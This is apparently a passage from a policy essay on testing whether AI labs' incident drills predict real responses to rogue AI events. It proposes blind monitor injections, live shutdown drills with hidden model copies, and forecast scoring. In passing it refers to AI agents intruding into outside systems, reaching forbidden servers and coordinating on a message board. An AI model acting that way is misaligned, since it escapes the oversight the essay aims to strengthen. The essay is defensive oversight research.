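The labelled checks come first because the other results are hard to interpret without them. If a page never reached the engineer, a missed blind injection isn't evidence of poor judgement. The check should begin with a harmless program doing something forbidden in a sandbox, because a test message sent straight to the pager would not test the sensor.

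A separate team should write the blind injections and keep them from the people who build the monitors, who might otherwise tune the monitors to the tests. To prevent memorisation, the writers could start from one problem, such as an agent using a password it was never given, and vary the workload, the route, the hour and the wording of the logs. They would pick a version at random and retire it after use. Real incidents with the details changed are a better basis for injections than invented ones, because handmade faults have represented real faults poorly in software testing.

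Some of the planted events should be harmless, such as an engineer copying a large number of files for a good reason. Otherwise a team that reports everything will get a perfect score. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other hazardous industries that looks for four ways an order can cause harm. In the case of a shutdown, staff can fail to order it, order it without need, order it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Most drills test only whether staff order the shutdown and whether they order it at the right time.

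Blind tests can erode trust, since people dislike learning that their employer has deceived them. A lab can reduce the damage by telling engineers, when they join the on-call rota, that any alert might be a test, without saying in advance which ones are. It can also report results by team, explain each test to those involved the same day, and keep the scores out of performance reviews.

### Making the decision cost something

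In the no-notice decision drill, the planted evidence should point to a real and valuable training run, and an order to pause should really pause it. This is the drill most likely to cause damage, so the lab needs to choose the run carefully. A run that has just saved a checkpoint loses little work if it stops. If a half-hour pause cost $10,000, an invented figure, one drill a month would cost $120,000 a year.

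To save money, the lab could let the drill's planners intercept an engineer's stop order before it takes effect. The drill would still record whether the engineer was willing to give the order. But staff would learn from the debriefings that orders given in tests never go through, and after a few months an engineer who suspected a test could order a stop without worrying about the consequences. Most of the orders should therefore take effect. If a stop would hurt people outside the lab, such as by withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on, interception is the only responsible choice, and the lab should treat the result as an optimistic estimate of the engineer's willingness to order a real stop.

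A live stop can use the same logic as error seeding. Before the exercise, an independent team starts ten harmless copies of a model in places the engineers might overlook, such as an old cluster or a colleague's abandoned experiment. The engineers know the date and can prepare freely, because preparation won't reveal where the copies are. If they stop eight of the ten and declare the shutdown complete, they have probably missed some real copies too. This can reveal more of the hidden faults than stopping a spare copy, because it tests whether the engineers' list of running copies is complete.

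An outside exercise should begin with a warning from outside the lab, as several of the 2026 incidents did or should have done. A partner organisation could write to the lab's public security address with evidence that one of the lab's agents had entered its systems. The exercise would measure how long the message took to reach somebody who could stop the agent. This delay can last for days, as the UK AISI incident showed. Senior people at every organisation involved would have to agree beforehand, and nobody should send a false report to the police or to a company that hasn't agreed to take part.

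### Keeping a hidden drill safe

The mystery patient drills in New York are a good model for the safeguards. Foote and colleagues told at most two employees at each hospital about the drill, and those employees helped coordinate the visit. The actor could end the exercise, and did so once a doctor or nurse had made a first assessment. If nobody assessed the patient within 30 minutes, the organisers stopped the drill and recorded a failure. A separate evaluator kept the times, so the actor didn't also have to judge the staff.

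An AI lab could similarly limit knowledge of a drill to three or four people, including somebody who understands the systems involved and somebody with the authority to call the drill off. This group would hold the sealed list of planted events and watch the exercise throughout. It would also control an abort signal, a message telling everyone that the event is a test and to stop responding. An intruder who learned the signal could use it to halt the response to a real attack, so responders should confirm it through a second channel before they stop.

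A harder problem is that regular blind drills give staff a reason to disbelieve real attacks. If a lab plants 12 convincing incidents a year and has three real ones, an engineer who assumes that every serious alert is a test will be right 80% of the time. The usual answer is to require staff to treat every alert as real until the informed group clears it, and to have the group clear a test only when it is over. Staff may still suspect a test, but the rule requires the same response either way.

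The informed group also needs its own rule, because its members are the most likely to mistake a real attack for the drill. They should compare what responders find with the sealed list, item by item. If responders report a compromised account that isn't on the list, the group should end the drill and tell them the compromise is real. It should do the same if an unrelated emergency begins elsewhere.

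A lab can check whether the rule works by asking responders, after every serious alert, real or planted, how likely they had thought it was to be a test. It can then compare their answers with how quickly they acted. If people who suspected a test were much slower, the programme would be making the lab less safe, and the lab should plant fewer events until the difference shrinks.

### Twelve labelled events and twelve blind ones

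Suppose a lab writes 24 scenarios, picks 12 at random to run labeled as drills, and runs the other 12 blind over a year. Without the random draw, planners might save the hardest scenarios for the blind tests, and the difference in difficulty would look like an effect of the label. The lab counts a scenario as caught if staff report it as serious within 30 minutes.

| | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
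|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Blind | 7 of 12 | 58% | 28% to 85% |

If labels made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five misses falling among the blind events. The lab can therefore be fairly sure that its labelled score is too optimistic, but it can't say by how much. A lab that misses one in six real events and a lab that misses seven in ten could both have got this result, and they need very different amounts of help.

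The lab would need roughly 94 blind injections to know the blind rate to within about ten percentage points either way. At one a month, that would take almost eight years, by which time the staff, the models and the monitors would all have changed. At two a week, it would take less than a year. That pace might tire people, though each engineer on a rota of 12 would face about eight tests. More importantly, such frequent tests would probably keep staff unusually alert and inflate the score.

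Labs could also pool their results. If eight labs each ran 12 blind injections and defined a catch the same way, they would have 96 results between them, enough for a useful estimate of how well the industry does on average. A lab could not tell from that estimate how far it was from the average.

It may be more useful to look at which events the staff missed. Suppose six of the twelve blind scenarios were loud, meaning they caused an obvious disruption, and six were quiet, and that staff caught five of the loud events but only two of the quiet ones. The sample is tiny, but the lab could tentatively forecast a higher detection rate for loud events than for quiet ones, instead of 58% for both.

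### Scoring forecasts against real events

A lab can test whether its drills predict its real response by recording forecasts and scoring them later. Before each drill, somebody outside the response team would estimate the chance that staff will catch the simulated event in time. Because nobody knows when a real event will happen, the forecaster would also file a conditional forecast each quarter, such as a 33% chance that staff will catch a quiet event if one occurs. A time stamp and a sealed copy would prevent anyone from changing the forecast afterwards.

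The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if staff caught the event and 0 if they didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the lab has ten real events the following year, five loud and five quiet. Staff catch all the loud ones and one of the quiet ones. Three forecasters, each relying on a different part of the drill record, would have done as follows:

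| Basis of the forecast | Chance of a catch | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled drills | 100% for every event | 0.40 |
| All blind drills | 58% for every event | 0.24 |
| Blind drills, by type of event | 83% if loud, 33% if quiet | 0.10 |

The labelled drills predicted worse than a coin toss. The overall blind rate nearly matched the 60% of real events that staff caught, but it predicted barely better than a coin toss because it didn't show which events staff would miss. Blind testing had closed the realism gap, but only the results by type had much predictive validity. Ten events are too few to be sure, so the lab would have to keep scoring for several years.

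Forecasts of response times work in a similar way. The forecaster gives a range that should contain the real time in nine cases out of ten, and the lab counts how often it does. If nobody stopped an event, its response time should count as above any forecast range, so that failures stay in the record.

### Near misses

All this depends on having real events to score. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) described the lack of any confirmed rogue AI incident as the most urgent gap in validating ways to detect one. Labs began disclosing such incidents a few weeks later, but a handful of cases spread across several companies can't validate one company's drills.

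Near misses can supply the missing numbers. A near miss is a real event that called for a response but did little or no harm, such as an agent reaching a forbidden server and doing nothing there. OpenAI's sighting of the agents' message board in May 2026 would have been a near miss if nothing more had happened. Gekker and colleagues recommend standard ways of describing and classifying near misses so that labs can learn from each other's. Labs could also use these records to score drills.

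Near misses are a biased sample, however, because the lab usually hears only about those that somebody noticed. A lab whose staff overlook half of all quiet events could have a flawless record on the rest. It should therefore search its old logs for events that nobody caught at the time, as Anthropic did in 2026, and record them as failures. The lab should also define a near miss by what the model or intruder did. If staff can decide afterwards that an event wasn't serious, events they handled badly may disappear from the record. A reviewer who sees the event but not the response could judge more fairly how serious it was.

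Near misses may also be easier to handle than real attacks, since in many of them no one resists the response. Forecasts that do well on near misses would be good evidence about whether a lab recognizes an incident and decides to act, but weaker evidence about whether it can stop an adversary that fights back.

If a lab scores well in drills but then responds poorly to a real event, it should trust its drills less. Similarly, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that if security measures looked adequate on paper but a breach still occurred, readers should have less confidence in assurances on paper.

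The lab could then publish three figures side by side. In the invented case, they would be 12 of 12 labelled events, 7 of 12 blind events and 6 of 10 real ones. Outsiders would learn much more from these figures than from a statement that the lab holds regular drills, and the lab would not have to reveal any scenario.

### What existing proposals leave out

Most published plans for AI emergencies recommend exercises but say little about how to tell whether the exercises predict a real response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that the industry had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They advise developers to write escalation procedures and hold regular exercises "to ensure their effectiveness". Exercises can ensure this only if success in them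 carries over to real events. The same problem affects Gekker and colleagues' call for "operationally validated" response playbooks, since exercises are one of the main ways they would validate them.

Governments may be tempted to count exercises because counting is easy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have held emergency exercises involving AI since 2024. Under that test, a two-hour discussion counts as much as a blind drill that ended in a real shutdown. Another criterion is whether reviews of real incidents exist, but no criterion in that group covers whether the reviews confirm what the exercises showed.

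*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that divide an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and ask AI providers to assess their own responses afterwards. A lab could compare those assessments with its drill results to see whether the drills predicted its real response. Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention, which they liken to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes.

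Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework for loss of control, arguing that the response should work even if both work poorly. That may be reasonable for the catastrophes the framework covers, which could be hard to overlook. For an incident like OpenAI's, this scope would exclude the step where the response failed in June.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) offers the most detailed plan for measurement, as part of a proposed reporting system for labs that is modelled on banking regulation. Exercises would measure how long staff take to assess a report, how long an intruder stays in the system, whether defenders adopt the recommended fixes, and how well the lab discloses what happened. Mehta would validate the system by comparing responses under it with responses under current practice. But both sets of responses would come from exercises, so a system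 that only improved performance in exercises would still pass.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something close to a forecast register. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and labs, cloud providers and government agencies would file time-stamped plans for how they would respond to each one. An organisation that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Drills and real incidents would both lead to updates of the library. With just one more field on the form, for how long the organisation expects its response to take, the authority could score that forecast first in a drill and later in a real incident.

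### Who should run the drills and see the results?

The lab has to run most of its own drills because nobody else knows its systems well enough to plant a convincing event every week. But a lab that designs and grades its own drills has a strong incentive to make them easy, and the leaked plans at Y-12 show how badly a drill can be compromised. The team that writes the blind injections should at least not report to the head of the team it is testing. The board should receive the raw counts before managers decide how to present them.

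Outside evaluators can add some independence without a change in the law. In New York, Foote and colleagues offered the mystery patient drills to 50 hospitals, and 49 accepted. Outsiders used the same scoring guide at every hospital, so the results were comparable. The organisers used them to set targets for later drills of masking the patient within one minute and isolating them within ten. They published pooled results, which probably made it easier for hospitals to agree to the drills. An AI evaluator that depends on the lab's goodwill for access is in a weaker position, as METR's researchers acknowledged. A contract that guarantees a fixed number of drills and the right to publish the counts would help.

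A regulator can test a company that would prefer not to take part. BSEE, the US agency that oversees offshore oil and gas, selects an operator and designs an unannounced oil-spill exercise with partners such as the US Coast Guard. In one two-day exercise, BSEE tested whether the operator DCOR could activate its incident management team and follow its approved spill plan. *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026) sets the year's requirements for the Coast Guard's programme of unannounced exercises and calls them a key tool for measuring preparedness.

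Official control doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. POGO, an American watchdog group, criticised a government report on these oil-spill exercises as vague. The report said "over-coaching" sometimes occurred but didn't explain the term. Coaching is one of the easiest ways to spoil a drill as a measurement, so a useful report would at least say how many exercises involved it.

Regulators also bring risks. Mehta warns that an agency with detailed safety reports could use them to monitor a lab's capabilities for other purposes, or to punish a lab that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how the agency may use the data and a rule that it collects as little as possible. For drills, the agency could collect only the counts and times and let its inspectors read the scenarios at the lab, because a central file of every lab's failed drills would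 be an attractive target for an intelligence service.

Mehta also borrows a check from banking. Regulators let large banks estimate their own risks, but a bank's figure may not fall below 72.5% of the figure a standard method gives. Mehta would have labs disclose both an internal and a standardised figure for a model's risk, so that outsiders can see any difference. A lab could likewise disclose its own blind drill results alongside an outside evaluator's. If the lab's planners found that staff caught 90% of blind events and the evaluator found 55%, one of them would probably be using easier events, and an auditor could start by comparing the two sets.

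Three parties could then divide the work according to how much each needs to know. The lab would run the labelled checks and most of the blind injections. An outside evaluator would run a random sample of the blind injections, hold the sealed forecasts and decide which real events count as near misses. A regulator would order an occasional no-notice drill and receive the times from all other drills, in the same format as the timelines in incident reports. The regulator could check, lab by lab, whether drill times predict real ones, even if the details never became public.
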